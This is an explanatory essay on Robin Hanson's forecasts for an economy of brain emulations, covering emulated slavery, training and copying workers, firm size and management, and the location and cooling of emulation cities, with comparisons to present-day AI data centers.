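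Frightened workers would not become careful just because their owner knew what they could do. An owner could measure the effect of fear by running the same copy twice from the same saved state, once with threats and once with rewards, and comparing the results. If Hanson is right about skilled work, selfish owners would learn to treat their workers well while keeping them as slaves.

### What an owner would gain

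An owner's income from a slave is the value of what the slave produces minus the cost of upkeep and management. If emulated labor sells for little more than its running cost, the owner earns almost nothing. As Hanson told io9, "it was higher wages that enticed slavers". Fenoaltea likewise notes that there is no point in owning people who produce only enough to keep themselves alive.

How much the owner keeps depends on whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%, a question Bayesian Investor raised about the book. With a running cost of 60 cents an hour, a 50% margin gives the owner 30 cents an hour, and a 1% margin gives 0.6 cents. One emulated overseer for every 100 slaves would cost 0.6 cents an hour per slave, which is all of the smaller margin. The owner would then lose money if customers paid even slightly more for the work of free emulations, as a reader of Hanson's review suggested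 they would.

Human owners couldn't save that money by overseeing the copies themselves. If they checked once a day on copies running at 1,000 times human speed, the copies would live through 2.7 years between visits. McCluskey compared such workers to sailors on the longest voyages, and expected emulated managers to sympathize with emulated staff. In Caplan's account, plantation owners dealt with that problem by choosing overseers who lacked sympathy. Owners of emulations would need to find only one such overseer, because they could copy that one.

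Thieves would have more to gain than people who own copies openly, because part of the margin repays the cost of training, and someone who steals a trained copy avoids that cost. The 1994 essay warned that a person who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves in secret.

The temptation to enslave emulations would probably be strongest at the beginning, while their work still sells for far more than it costs. Owners of scarce computers would usually collect that surplus whether the workers were slaves or free. But if one company had the only emulation that could do a job, owning that worker would be very valuable. The law would also have had the least time to adapt.

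### Forecasts that depend on the answer

An hour of computing costs the same for a slave as for a free emulation, so the minimum cost of labor is the same for both. Slave owners, like lenders to free emulations, would add copies until another hour of work was worth no more than it cost. Free emulations might stop copying themselves a little sooner, but lenders would favor those who didn't. Total output should therefore be similar with or without slavery, unless fear makes slaves' work much better or worse.

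The division of income depends heavily on who owns the workers. If a job pays $1 an hour and the copy costs 60 cents to run, the other 40 cents can go to the worker, the clan, a lender or an owner. Many of Hanson's predictions about incentives assume that emulations can own things and make contracts. For example, a clan can pay for its members' training and take a share of their wages only if the members own their wages.

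## Organizing firms when trained workers can be copied

The wage formula divides the cost of training among all the copies that use it. If training a structural engineer costs $500,000 and each copy works 20,000 hours, training adds $25 to the cost of an hour of work with one copy, 25 cents with 100 copies, and 1/400 of a cent with a million.

Firms would probably respond by training people much more thoroughly. Suppose another $1 million of teaching made the engineer 1% more productive, and an hour's work sold for about 60 cents, the running cost in the earlier examples. Each copy's 20,000 hours would sell for $12,000, so the extra teaching would add $120 per copy and pay for itself at about 8,300 copies. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay about future AI rather than emulations, similarly concludes that a company that can copy its workers can afford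 to give them PhDs in every relevant field and decades of business case studies.

Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) describes how firms might begin copying trained workers. The project that builds the first cheap emulation employs engineers who know its design. The project could emulate one of them, run the emulation at high speed until it had learned whatever else the work required, and then copy it many times. Once that cost less than hiring, the project would be short of computers rather than experts.

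### Choosing which trainee to copy

A firm can also train 100 candidates and copy only the best. If their productivity after training follows a bell curve, the best should be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Training all 100 costs $50 million, which is $25 per hour worked if the best candidate has 100 copies and a quarter of a cent if it has a million. Returns diminish as the pool grows, since training 10,000 candidates costs 100 times as much but should raise the best only to about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

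Copying trained workers changes what makes a good training course. Suppose graduates of a conventional course differ in productivity by a standard deviation of 10%, and an experimental course lowers the average by 5% but doubles the standard deviation. An employer who needs all the graduates should choose the conventional course, but a firm that copies only the best of 100 should choose the experimental one. Its best graduate produces about 45% more than the conventional average, compared with 25% more for the best conventional graduate.

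Hanson expects firms to train a varied group of candidates and then fill jobs with nearly identical copies of the best one. Most differences from that trainee would make a copy worse at the job. Uniform workers are also easier to plan around, because a manager who knows how long one copy takes to check a beam knows how long they all take. Hanson suggested in 1994 that standardized workers would build a reputation more easily, presumably because a client who has hired one copy knows what to expect from the next.

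The candidates can also be copies of one person. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined teaching thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, then copying the best performers for another round. Copies of one person presumably vary less than strangers do, so each round would gain less, but the gains would accumulate.

*Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* argues that picking the best candidate stops working when a job needs many independent skills. If a job needs five skills, each at a level that one trainee in ten reaches, only one trainee in 100,000 will have them all. Repeated rounds could also help with this problem. A firm could train ten copies in the first skill, copy the best one ten times, train those copies in the second skill, and so on, using 50 trainees over five rounds. This method suits skills that people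 can learn one after another, but does little for talents they must have from the start.

The winner might have been lucky. If test scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with real productivity, the top scorer out of 100 will on average be 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, not 2.5. A firm could reduce the role of luck by giving 100 copies of each candidate a different hour-long task, which takes 10,000 hours and costs $6,000. However, using more copies would not show any sooner whether an engineer's bridges last 50 years.

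### Pricing a skill like software

In the 1994 essay, Hanson expected the economics of training to resemble the economics of software, with labor selling for well above the cost of running another copy. Suppose a clan spends $50 million to train and select an expert on one make of industrial pump, customers want 10 million hours of the expert's time, and running a copy costs 60 cents an hour. The clan has to charge an average of $5.60 an hour to recover its $50 million. It might charge $50 to a factory that has had to shut down and $1 to a technical college, since any price above 60 cents helps cover the initial investment.

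The price holds only if the clan controls how many copies are for hire. Hanson thought some clans would decide this centrally, so that no copy could make more copies on its own, while others might manage with informal rules. Shulman pointed out that pirates would gain more from copying workers than they do from copying software, because businesses spend much more on labor than on software. High prices would also give a second clan a reason to train its own pump expert. High prices should last longest in trades too small to repay two clans for their training.

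### How long a trained copy stays useful

Hanson expects minds to become inflexible as they adapt to their surroundings, even on hardware that never wears out. He told The Jim Rutt Show that a typical emulation would run at about 1,000 times human speed and need to retire after roughly a subjective century, or about five weeks of clock time. In the book, he allows up to a few subjective centuries.

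Hanson argues mainly by analogy. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he proposed that anything that adapts to one context becomes harder to adapt to another, and gave brains, software, product designs and species as examples. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that the Linux operating system and the Apache web server have become more flexible through years of patching. Hanson answered that such programs last because they keep their basic architecture and only add to it. When a new problem needs a different architecture, programmers usually start again. This seems a fair description of software, but it doesn't show how long a brain would last. Everyone who has lived to 100 has also had an aging body, so nobody knows how much of the mental decline in old people comes from experience alone.

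A saved copy doesn't age, so the firm could store its engineer at 50 and start every new copy from that state. The stored engineer's knowledge would go out of date, quickly if the economy was doubling every month. To update it, the firm could wake one copy, have it study for a subjective month, and save the result as the new template. With one such update every clock month, a template with a century of mental flexibility left would last a century of clock time. An engineer who worked continuously at 1,000 times human speed would use up the same century in five weeks. Aging would therefore matter most for managers and others who have to remember what has happened since they started.

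New copies would also have to learn about their workplace. An engineer copied from another firm would know how to design a bridge but not which clients change their minds. Once one copy had learned this, the firm could copy that one instead. But Hanson assumes that nobody can merge two copies after they have diverged. If one has spent a year at the German plant and another a year at the Brazilian plant, the firm can't combine them into an engineer who knows both.

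### Copies made for a single task

Hanson estimates that task copies cut costs by a factor of two or three. That is roughly what a firm saves by not running its workers while they rest, as in the earlier examples of 12-hour and eight-hour days. Shulman adds that a firm could start every task copy from the moment the original was most alert, and that this might raise productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. For longer projects, the firm could store a new starting point once the worker had read the background material.

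The firm loses whatever a task copy learns. With a 12-hour day, a worker who continues costs $1.20 per hour worked, compared with 60 cents for a task copy, so experience has to double the worker's output before continuing is cheaper. A beginner might double their output in a few weeks, but a plumber with 20 years' experience won't. It would make sense for the firm to let workers continue while a job is new to them, then use task copies of whoever learned it best.

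Learning would be slow even if some copies continued. In Hanson's example of the leisurely plumber, only one of each day's 1,000 copies continues to the next day, so the plumber remembers one job in a thousand. If the other 999 each left a note that took a minute to read, reading them all would take nearly 17 hours. Software could search the notes, but a plumber who had seen the same odd leak ten times might notice something that ten plumbers who each saw it once would not write down.

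A project that divides into parts is a better case for copying. Hanson describes a programmer who designs the main modules of a large system and then splits into copies, one for each module. Those copies split again to write the smaller parts. After the parts are tested, most of the copies end, and one is left to test the whole system. All the copies remember why they chose the overall design, which human programming teams often have trouble explaining to new members. The remaining copy remembers writing only a small part of the code, but the firm could store the others and wake the one that wrote the relevant part when a bug appears.

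Task copies save less when workers run very fast. Moving an emulation's 700 terabytes onto new hardware takes about five seconds over 700 parallel links. That hardly matters for an hour's work at human speed, but at 1,000 times human speed the same work takes 3.6 seconds. The computer would spend longer loading the worker than running it, and the job would cost 2.4 times as much, which cancels most or all of the saving. A firm could avoid this by restoring only the synapses that changed during the last task.

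### Copying whole teams

Copying people one at a time would confuse their friendships. If two friends each make several copies, it isn't clear which copies are friends with each other. Hanson suggested copying teams of perhaps 100 or 1,000 people together, including friends and lovers, and having them end or retire together. In large labor markets, he expects these teams almost never to break up and to socialize mostly among themselves. People with rarer skills would come and go more independently.

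A team that has worked together also knows things that no member knows alone, such as whose estimates are always too low. Copying the whole team preserves this knowledge, and selection can improve it. Suppose a firm has five candidates for each of six jobs, which makes 15,625 possible teams. Trying each team for an hour would take 93,750 subjective hours and cost about $56,000. Trying each for 100 hours would reveal more about how well people get along, but would cost $5.6 million. No employer today could run this experiment, because human candidates can join only one team at a time.

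Patel expects AI firms to copy successful teams too, and gives the early SpaceX staff as an example of a team that could take on a thousand projects at once. But a famous team may owe part of its success to luck, or to a problem that happened to suit it. A firm that copied such a team a thousand times would soon learn whether this was true, but only after paying for the copies.

Team copying also makes it harder to hire only the people a firm needs. A firm that wants one more accountant would have to pay $3.60 an hour for a team of six instead of 60 cents for the accountant alone. Hanson expects team members to differ in what they know and how they think, which should help them catch each other's mistakes, but a thousand copies of a team would all miss the same ones.

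### Faster managers

To show how speed could change management, Hanson uses a firm with 341 employees. Each boss supervises four people, so the 256 workers have 64 line bosses, and above them are 16 managers, four executives and a chief. The top 21 spend most of their time in meetings. Hanson replaces them with one emulation running at 21 times human speed, which removes the need for meetings among them. The line bosses speed up temporarily when they talk to it.

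The fast boss has 21 subjective hours for every clock hour, or about 20 minutes for each of the 64 line bosses. In the original firm, a manager with four line bosses could give each at most 15 minutes per hour, and only if the manager never talked to anyone higher up. If running cost is proportional to speed, the fast boss costs as much as the 21 managers it replaces. If memory is the main expense, as it is at today's prices, the fast boss costs far less, because the firm stores the synapses of one brain instead of 21.

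But the same reasoning applies to the workers. The firm could replace its 256 workers with 16 running at 16 times human speed, under four line bosses and a chief who run just as fast. These 21 emulations would do the same amount of work in the same time, with far fewer people to coordinate. A large firm with one fast boss makes sense only if the workers have to be slow or numerous, for example because they operate heavy machinery, serve human customers, or use 256 different skills. Hanson expects speeds to vary by job, with managers and programmers among the fastest, since fast emulations can coordinate more tasks while slow ones do fewer tasks better.

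Even without emulations, firms have been moving toward having each manager oversee more people. According to IZA World of Labor's *Can firms oversee more workers with fewer managers?*, the number of people reporting directly to US chief executives doubled between 1986 and 2008. More knowledgeable workers can work more independently, so they need less of a manager's time. Thorough training would make emulated workers very knowledgeable.

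Economists who study knowledge hierarchies explain much of management as a system in which workers try to solve problems themselves and pass the hard ones up to an expert. Suppose each worker can solve 80% of problems, and each request for help takes the expert a tenth of the time a worker spends on a problem. One expert can then support 50 workers. If better training raises the 80% to 90%, the expert can support 100.

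In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) use this kind of model to study firms that combine humans with AI. They find that a firm never uses identical machines at both levels, because the second machine could solve only the problems that the first could solve alone. The same should hold for copies. An emulated lawyer who is stuck gains nothing by asking a copy with the same training, and if running an expert costs no more than running a novice, the firm can put experts in every job. Managers would still have to set priorities and settle disputes, and the firm would still need specialists whose knowledge takes too long for everyone to learn. It could also use copies that had already spent a thousand hours on the problem, though the model doesn't include them.

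### Clans as employers' partners

Hanson expects clans to negotiate wages, borrow money and accept legal liability for their members. A firm hiring a copy it had never met could then rely on the clan's reputation. Suppose a clan has a million copies running at human speed, each working 4,380 hours a year and earning the clan one cent an hour above cost. The clan makes $43.8 million a year because customers trust it. If one copy steals $1,000 and customers conclude that all the others might do the same, the clan could lose far more than the $1,000 stolen.

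The clan therefore has a strong reason to police its members, but the thief may not care about the clan's income. Punishment would be a weak threat to a task copy with half an hour left to run. But that copy couldn't use the money either, unless it could pass it on.

Clans might also invest in the firms that employ their members. A worker who learns a firm's unusual methods becomes more useful to that firm but not to others, so the firm could later refuse to pay for the extra skill. Workers who foresee this have little reason to learn the methods. If the worker's clan owns part of the firm, it gets some of the benefit in profits even if wages don't rise. Hanson thinks this would encourage firms to develop distinctive ways of working, and encourage employees to be useful rather than just look good in evaluations.

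This incentive grows with the size of the clan's stake. A clan that owns 5% of a firm gets only five cents of every dollar its members save the firm. But a clan that owned much more, and also supplied all the engineers, could threaten to withdraw them all at once. Hanson also expects nepotism to be a bigger problem with clans than with families. If the buyer at one company and the seller at another are copies of the same person, their employers have good reason to check the price.

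### Copies with the same aims

Much of the conflict in firms arises because employees want things their employer doesn't. Shulman argued that copying could remove this conflict. A firm could test one emulation's loyalties, then keep replacing its copies with fresh ones before experience can change their values. The same method would hold a cartel together. Shulman used the word "superorganism" for a group whose members would accept being deleted for the sake of its shared aims, and expected such groups to outcompete emulations who cared mainly about themselves. In a market where pay barely covers the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers.

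Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that the parts of organisms and organizations share values closely on a small scale, as in a brain or a team, and much less on a large one. Uniform values are a disadvantage when parts of a system have to adapt to different conditions. A firm that always restarts the same emulation also loses what its copies learn. The emulation that is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson thought contracts and property rights would achieve most of the gains more cheaply, particularly since an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before being copied. He accepted that workers trained from the same template would coordinate a bit better.

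Copies with identical values can still have conflicting aims, as when each wants to be the one that survives. A reader of Hanson's post similarly argued that copies who all put the individual first would gain little from being alike. Shulman's argument therefore depends on finding people who already care about the group, since copying would only multiply them.

Restarting copies suits some jobs much better than others. A firm could restart its auditors every day and lose very little, but a sales manager restarted that often wouldn't remember customers from one day to the next. For work that depends on relationships, the firm has to let its copies change and accept that their aims may change too.

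### How large firms would become

Hanson predicts that firms will be larger and better managed, with bigger market shares and lower markups. Patel's reason for the larger size draws on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that firms exist because it is often cheaper to coordinate people inside a company than to buy every service in the market. If internal coordination gets cheaper, companies should grow. Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers and review every product plan.

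Copying could also lower the cost of dealing with other companies. Two companies that both employ members of a trusted clan might need fewer lawyers to reach an agreement. Hanson also describes a sealed computer, or "safe", in which two task copies can exchange secrets and which outputs only a yes or no. Companies considering a joint project could each send in a copy that knew the company's finances, and they would learn only whether the project was worthwhile. Under Coase's argument, copying would therefore lead to larger firms only if it improved coordination inside firms more than it improved trade between them.

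Hanson's *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* lists four weaknesses of today's large firms, taken from the economist Oliver Williamson: employees lose sight of what their work is for, senior managers are less accountable to shareholders and junior staff, large bonuses are hard to offer, and information gets distorted as it passes between layers. A fast boss would help most with distortion. If each step between layers preserves 90% of the information that matters, about 66% gets from top to bottom in the 341-person firm with five layers, and 81% in the version with three. But Hanson expects emulations to flatter their bosses more and criticize them less than people do now, which would increase the distortion at each step.

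Hanson also read the data on profits as showing that the largest firms are usually too big, and he thought Williamson's list didn't fully explain why. A large company could give each division the accounts, incentives and freedom of a separate firm, and should then do at least as well as if it broke up. He preferred the explanation that chief executives could run companies this way but don't want to, because it would leave them with less to do and less reason for high pay. Emulated chief executives would presumably feel the same, unless firms tested many candidates and copied those willing to leave the divisions alone.

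Lower markups are plausible in big occupations, where several clans can each spread their training costs over millions of copies and where poor customers care mostly about price. They are much less plausible for the pump expert, whose work costs 60 cents an hour to provide and has to sell for $5.60. If emulated firms specialize as finely as Hanson expects, many of their services could be more like the pump expert's.

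AI firms might grow larger than firms of emulations because AI may be able to merge what its copies learn. Patel expects the central AI to absorb the experience of every copy, including each customer conversation and engineering decision, and suggests that it could be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for it. At 60 cents per subjective hour, that would buy about 19 million subjective years of an emulated chief executive's time. But an emulation becomes inflexible after a subjective century or so, so the rest of the time would have to go to copies, who would report to the chief executive in memos and meetings much as managers do now.

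Patel was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and doesn't expect one of them to take over the economy. A company needs profits and losses to show whether its plans are any good, and a very large one can drift away from what customers want without noticing. Patel also expects shareholders to have more trouble controlling managers who know everything about the company while the shareholders know no more than they do today. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of automated companies, software replaces nearly all managers but human boards remain. If the managers were emulations, such a board would also have to cope with their speed. A boss running at 21 times human speed would experience 21 months between monthly meetings.

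## Locating and cooling emulation cities

In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson forecasts that most emulations will live in a handful of huge, dense cities, or perhaps in just one. Firms could instead put them wherever power and land were cheapest, since a fast boss can meet its staff in a virtual office even when the computers that run them are in different buildings or countries. But signals take time to travel, which is one of Hanson's main reasons for expecting emulations to cluster.

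### How far apart emulations can meet

A quick human reaction takes about 0.1 seconds, and people can talk comfortably over a link with a shorter delay than that. For an emulation at 1,000 times human speed, the same reaction takes 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 km in that time, enough to go 15 km and back, so Hanson concludes that such emulations have to be within 15 km of each other to meet well in virtual reality. At other speeds:

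greatest distance = 15,000 km / speed relative to a human

Emulations at human speed could be on different continents, those at 100 times human speed could be 150 km apart, and those at a million times human speed could be at most 15 meters apart. Hanson expects the fastest emulations to live mostly at the edges of cities, presumably because a central location would put hardly anyone else within reach.

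The real distances would be shorter because light moves about a third more slowly in glass fiber, which cuts 15 km to 10 km, and because switches and indirect cable routes add delay. But the memory in today's supercomputers would let emulations run at about 125 times human speed at best. At that speed, they could be 80 km apart even over fiber, so the first emulations could spread across a metropolitan region.

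Conversation gets worse gradually beyond the limit. Two emulations running at 1,000 times human speed and 150 km apart would wait one subjective second for each reply. Between New York and London, they would wait 37 seconds. They could both slow down to 100 times human speed for an hour's meeting, but their colleagues at home would live through ten hours. One of them could instead move to the other's city, but even a five-second transfer would last 83 subjective minutes for the colleagues waiting there, which is fine for an occasional visit but too long for a daily commute.

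### Suppliers and physical work

Moving objects is much slower than moving minds. A truck takes 15 minutes to drive 15 km at 60 km/h, which feels like more than ten days to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. If a cooling pump fails, a spare in the same building is far more useful than one across town. Hanson therefore expects very local production.

He also estimates that perhaps 20% of emulations do physical tasks. In *Em City By Combo Auction*, he puts most of them outside the city center, in small bodies suited to work such as mining, manufacturing and transport. The center would mostly house office workers' computers, along with the power, cooling and repair equipment they need.

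Sharing suppliers is a familiar advantage of cities. A data center that needs a certain testing machine for one hour in 1,000 can't justify buying it, but 1,000 neighboring data centers could keep it in use. Human cities also let firms share specialist workers, but emulations would gain less from this. A firm that needs an expert in pump failures could load a copy onto a local computer, wherever the expert usually lives.

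### Gains and costs of a larger city

*Cities as Economic Engines* (2020) points out that businesses already choose urban areas despite expensive property, higher wages, congestion, pollution and crime, so they must be more productive there. According to *Brain Emulation Economies*, when a city's population doubles, output per person rises by about 10%, patents per person rise by 21%, and each person needs 11% less road. But crime per person rises by 12%, and the cost of traffic congestion per person rises by 34%.

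Suppose a worker in a city of a million people produces $100 a day and loses $10 of it to traffic. If each doubling of the population raises output by 10% and the loss by 34%, what remains rises from $90 to a peak of about $119 after six doublings, at 64 million people. If virtual meetings cut the initial loss to $1, the peak comes after 18 doublings, at about 260 billion people. Nobody knows whether these percentages would hold in a city thousands of times larger than any today, but removing most of the congestion clearly favors much larger cities.

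The 10% gain may be too high for emulations. Part of it arises because large cities attract more productive people, but every emulation city could run copies of the same workers.

Hanson also sees a historical pattern in community size. Foragers lived in bands of 20 to 50, farmers in villages of 500 to 2,000, and most people now live in metropolitan areas of 100,000 to 10 million. Each size is roughly the square of the one before, so the next would be about a trillion. Three wide ranges are weak evidence for such a rule, and a trillion copies drawing 400 watts each would use more than 100 times as much electricity as the world does now.

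Caplan doubted that emulations would cluster at all. In remarks Hanson quotes, he wrote that it wasn't clear what would count as urban concentration, pointed out that telecommuting hadn't done much so far, and asked whether being virtual would remove most of the social reasons to live near others. Hanson replied that virtual reality makes telecommuting a nearly perfect substitute for meeting in person, at least over short distances. Fast emulations would notice delays across a city, some emulations would do physical work, and all of them would need hardware that somebody has to power and maintain.

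Hanson's argument requires virtual meetings to be good enough to end commuting but not good enough over long distances to make cities pointless. Signal delay explains this difference, but only for fast emulations. Caplan's doubts are well founded for emulations running at human speed, because one in Norway could work in a virtual office in Texas with almost no noticeable delay. Even fast emulations might need only their own team nearby. If teams of up to 1,000 mostly socialize among themselves, as Hanson expects, each team could live in an isolated data center unless it often had to talk to outsiders.

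### Removing 100 gigawatts of heat

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Suppose a city's computers use 100 gigawatts, nearly as much electricity as Japan uses on average. If a copy uses 400 watts at human speed, and power use rises in proportion to speed, the city could run 250 million copies at human speed or 250,000 at 1,000 times human speed.

1. Heating a cubic meter of water by 1°C takes about 4.19 million joules, so a rise of 10°C absorbs 41.9 million.
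2. The city produces 100 billion joules of heat per second. Dividing by 41.9 million gives about 2,400 cubic meters of water per second, roughly the average flow over Niagara Falls.
3. If the water enters at 0°C and leaves at 98°C, each cubic meter absorbs almost ten times as much heat, and the city needs only about 240 cubic meters per second.
4. If it enters as ice, melting absorbs another 334,000 joules per kilogram. The flow falls to about 130 cubic meters per second, measured as water.

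Hanson suggests cooling the city by pumping in ice slurry and taking out water near its boiling point. Solid ice can't flow through pipes, so the slurry must contain liquid, and the city would need more than 130 cubic meters of it per second. EPFL describes pumpable ice as small crystals carried in a liquid such as brine. With half of the mass frozen, the city would need about 170 cubic meters per second.

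Making the ice also takes energy. If the freezing plants start with water at 15°C and remove five joules of heat for each joule of electricity, supplying the city entirely with ice would take about 11 gigawatts, which adds a third of a cent to the cost of a subjective hour. The plants would release about 64 gigawatts of heat, but they could stand outside the city, where space is cheaper. Ice roughly halves the flow compared with using the same 15°C water unfrozen and letting it reach 98°C, so it is worth making only if space for pipes is expensive.

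Computers cooled by near-boiling water must be at least as hot as the water. The minimum heat from erasing a bit rises in proportion to absolute temperature, so it is about 27% higher at 98°C than at 20°C. In *Em City By Combo Auction*, Hanson imagined air cooling at the edge of the city, water closer in, and perhaps molten salt near the center. Common industrial salts melt well above 100°C, so the central computers would have to run even hotter.

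Cooling by evaporation would take much less water, about 40 cubic meters per second, but the city would lose all of it to the air. Many data centers already use this method. According to the University of Maryland's *The neverending thirst of air cooling*, an average data center with evaporative cooling towers can use as much water in a year as a small city.

### Whether pipes limit the size of a city

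If a city doubles in length, width and height, it produces eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface for coolant to enter through. A city producing 100 gigawatts of heat would still have enough surface. *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies* lists an estimate by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that branching pipes could remove 10 kilowatts through each square centimeter. At that rate, 100 gigawatts could leave through a square about 32 meters on a side.

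In a branching system, a few large pipes enter the city and divide repeatedly until small channels pass every computer. A second set of pipes carries the warm water out. In a design Hanson describes, the share of the city's volume filled by pipes rises by the same amount each time the city doubles in volume, so it grows with the logarithm of city size. If pipes filled 10% of a small city and each doubling added two percentage points, they would fill 50% after 20 doublings, when the city was about a million times larger.

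Cooling pipes would fill the entire city after 45 doublings in size, so their share of the space can't grow this way forever. A reader of Hanson's blog raised this objection, and a reply under *City Travel Scaling* was that a city can change other things, such as the water pressure, instead of just adding pipes. Growth would stop being worthwhile before that point. If each doubling makes emulations 10% more productive, the gain outweighs the lost space until pipes fill about 78% of the city. Hanson's general argument is that the gains from size eventually outgrow a logarithmic loss, but that holds only while there is room for more pipes.

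The logarithm also requires water to flow faster in larger pipes. If a city and its pipes double in every dimension, the pipes still fill the same share of the volume. Each pipe's cross-section is four times as large, but it has to carry eight times as much water, so the water must move twice as fast. Wider pipes have less friction, which helps for a while. But accelerating water to 20 meters per second takes about two atmospheres of pressure, and each further doubling of speed quadruples the pressure needed. Once the water can't go any faster, the share of the volume that pipes need grows in proportion to the city's width. Hanson says the design also works for turbulent flow, but this limit would apply to any design.

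Animals also depend on branching pipes, but their heat output scales less favorably. When an animal's mass doubles, its metabolism rises by only about 68%, so each kilogram produces 16% less heat. The physicist Geoffrey West attributes this to the limits of circulation. Hanson doubts West's theories, and argues in *City Travel Scaling* that if West is right about this one, evolution must have missed better designs that engineers now know. If cities scaled like animals, each doubling would raise productivity by 10% but cut the computing in a cubic meter by 16%, so the loss would outweigh the gain.

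Hanson bases his estimate that pipes fill about half the city on the equal split between spending on reversible hardware and spending on energy and cooling, treating pipes and the space for them as the main expense in cooling. But a share of spending need not equal a share of volume, and some of the energy and cooling money would go to power plants, which can be outside the city.

The 100-gigawatt example allows a rough check. If each 12-kilowatt server takes up a cubic meter, including access space, the city has 8.3 million cubic meters of hardware. Suppose this hardware is spread evenly across a round city 15 km wide, and all the water comes from the edge. The water travels an average of 2.5 km in and 2.5 km out, which takes about 42 minutes at two meters per second. If the water warms by 10°C, the pipes hold 6 million cubic meters, or 42% of the combined volume of pipes and hardware. If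 it goes in as ice and comes out near boiling, the pipes take up only 4%. Packing the hardware ten times as densely would raise that to 29%. Half is therefore possible, but the share depends heavily on the coolant and on how tightly the computers are packed.

### What central space would cost

Firms that want to be within 15 km of as many others as possible would compete for the center and push up rents there. Wheaton (2020), in *The Economic Theory of Urban Form*, describes how higher rents lead developers of human cities to build more densely. *Infrastructure*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, predicts that emulation cities will likewise extend higher and deeper underground. It also predicts that central computers will do more work per cubic meter, even if each unit of work costs more. Lighter computers would go near the tops of buildings because they need less structural support.

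Today's rents would add almost nothing to the running cost. Suppose space costs $900 per square meter a year, roughly the price of good offices in Manhattan, and has three-meter ceilings. Space for a server that takes up one cubic meter then costs 3.4 cents an hour. The server in the $0.60 example runs 30 copies, so each copy's share is about a tenth of a cent an hour.

A valuable location could cost far more. If being in the center makes each copy 10% more productive, an hour of work worth 60 cents becomes worth 66 cents, and a server running 30 copies earns an extra $1.80 an hour. Firms would bid up the rent until the landlord collected the whole $1.80. A central copy would then both earn and cost about 66 cents an hour, so it would be no better off than a copy at the edge.

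Even that rent might not justify denser hardware. The server costs $17.94 an hour. A version that cost 10% more but took half the space would add $1.79 an hour and save half a cubic meter, so it would be worth buying only if rent exceeded about $3.60 per cubic meter an hour. Copies would have to be 20% more productive in the center to support a rent that high. Rent would matter more as computers became cheaper. If the server's cost fell by 99%, even the Manhattan rent would make up 16% of the total.

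In human cities, smaller centers form around the main one and relieve the pressure on it. Teaching slides from the MIT Center for Real Estate explain that a firm in the main center has to pay higher wages to make up for its workers' longer commutes, as well as higher rent. In their example, a central firm pays about $13,500 extra per worker in wages and $4,250 in rent. Emulations don't commute, so most of a firm's reason to leave the center would disappear.

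### Allocating space by auction

Space in such a city would be hard to sell one piece at a time. A firm might want two adjoining rooms but have no use for either alone, and their value would depend on how much cooling was available. In *City By Combo Auction*, Hanson proposed letting people bid on packages of land, utilities and local rules. A computer would then find the most valuable set of bids that could be satisfied together.

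Suppose two rooms share a pipe that can cool ten servers. One firm bids $100 for both rooms and needs to cool nine servers. Two other firms bid $60 and $50 for one room each, and each needs to cool six. Their bids add up to $110, but the pipe can't cool twelve servers, so the first firm gets both rooms. To handle gradual change, a bid could include an option to keep the space at the same price, with compensation if the city later revoked the option.

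Hanson expected the first emulation cities to be more open to this system than existing cities, where owners and officials would resist it. His version for emulations also lets bidders specify conditions such as vibration, surface temperature, explosion risk and distance to particular neighbors.

A simpler version has worked in one building. Goossens, Onderstal and colleagues describe in *Combinatorial auction design for real-estate markets* how a Dutch housing association used such an auction in 2011 to rent out 7,000 square meters in Amsterdam. The rules limited the load on the shafts that carried heating, electricity and other utilities. After eight hours, 39 of the 114 bidders had won 95% of the space. The computer took less than three seconds to choose the winners in each round.

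That auction avoided the hardest part of Hanson's proposal. Bidders could choose from only 1,214 valid spaces, and the design assumed that they didn't care who their neighbors were. In an emulation city, being close to particular neighbors is most of what a firm would pay for. Computing time could also be a problem. In tests by Goossens and colleagues with 2,500 bidders making 40 bids each, finding the best allocation took up to 14 minutes on an ordinary computer of the time. To bidders running at 1,000 times human speed, that would feel like nearly ten days.

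### Why humans would live elsewhere

At $1.80 per cubic meter per hour, a 60-square-meter apartment with 2.5-meter ceilings would cost $270 an hour, or about $2.4 million a year. Humans would gain little from paying this, since they can talk to anyone on Earth without much delay.

Humans might not survive in emulation cities. *Infrastructure* expects these cities to control dust, humidity and vibration carefully to protect the computers, but they might allow temperatures, pressures and chemicals that would be toxic to humans. Transport would suit machines. Robin Hanson says in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that the cities would leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". He told readers of the book not to count on this lasting, and Reason reports that he thinks later economies could fill the Earth within a few decades.

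### Where companies build data centers now

The largest AI data centers under construction in 2025 and 2026 went mainly to places where companies could get power quickly. OpenAI's Stargate campus is in Abilene, Texas, where wind and natural gas are plentiful. Meta chose farmland in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where the local utility agreed to build new gas plants. In Memphis, xAI brought in its own gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power in time.

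These companies needed large sites, but the price of land hardly mattered. At $425,000 for each installed 12-kilowatt server, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $35 billion. A thousand hectares at $50,000 each would add $50 million, or 0.14%.

Signal delay had little influence on where AI data centers were built, since someone using a chatbot won't notice an extra 50 milliseconds. Microsoft linked AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 km apart, to work on the same training jobs. A round trip over that distance takes at least 11 milliseconds in fiber, which would feel like 11 seconds to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. Delay does determine where some computers go. Trading firms put theirs in the same buildings as the stock exchanges' machines, and Amazon keeps the data centers in each of its cloud regions within about 100 km of one another.

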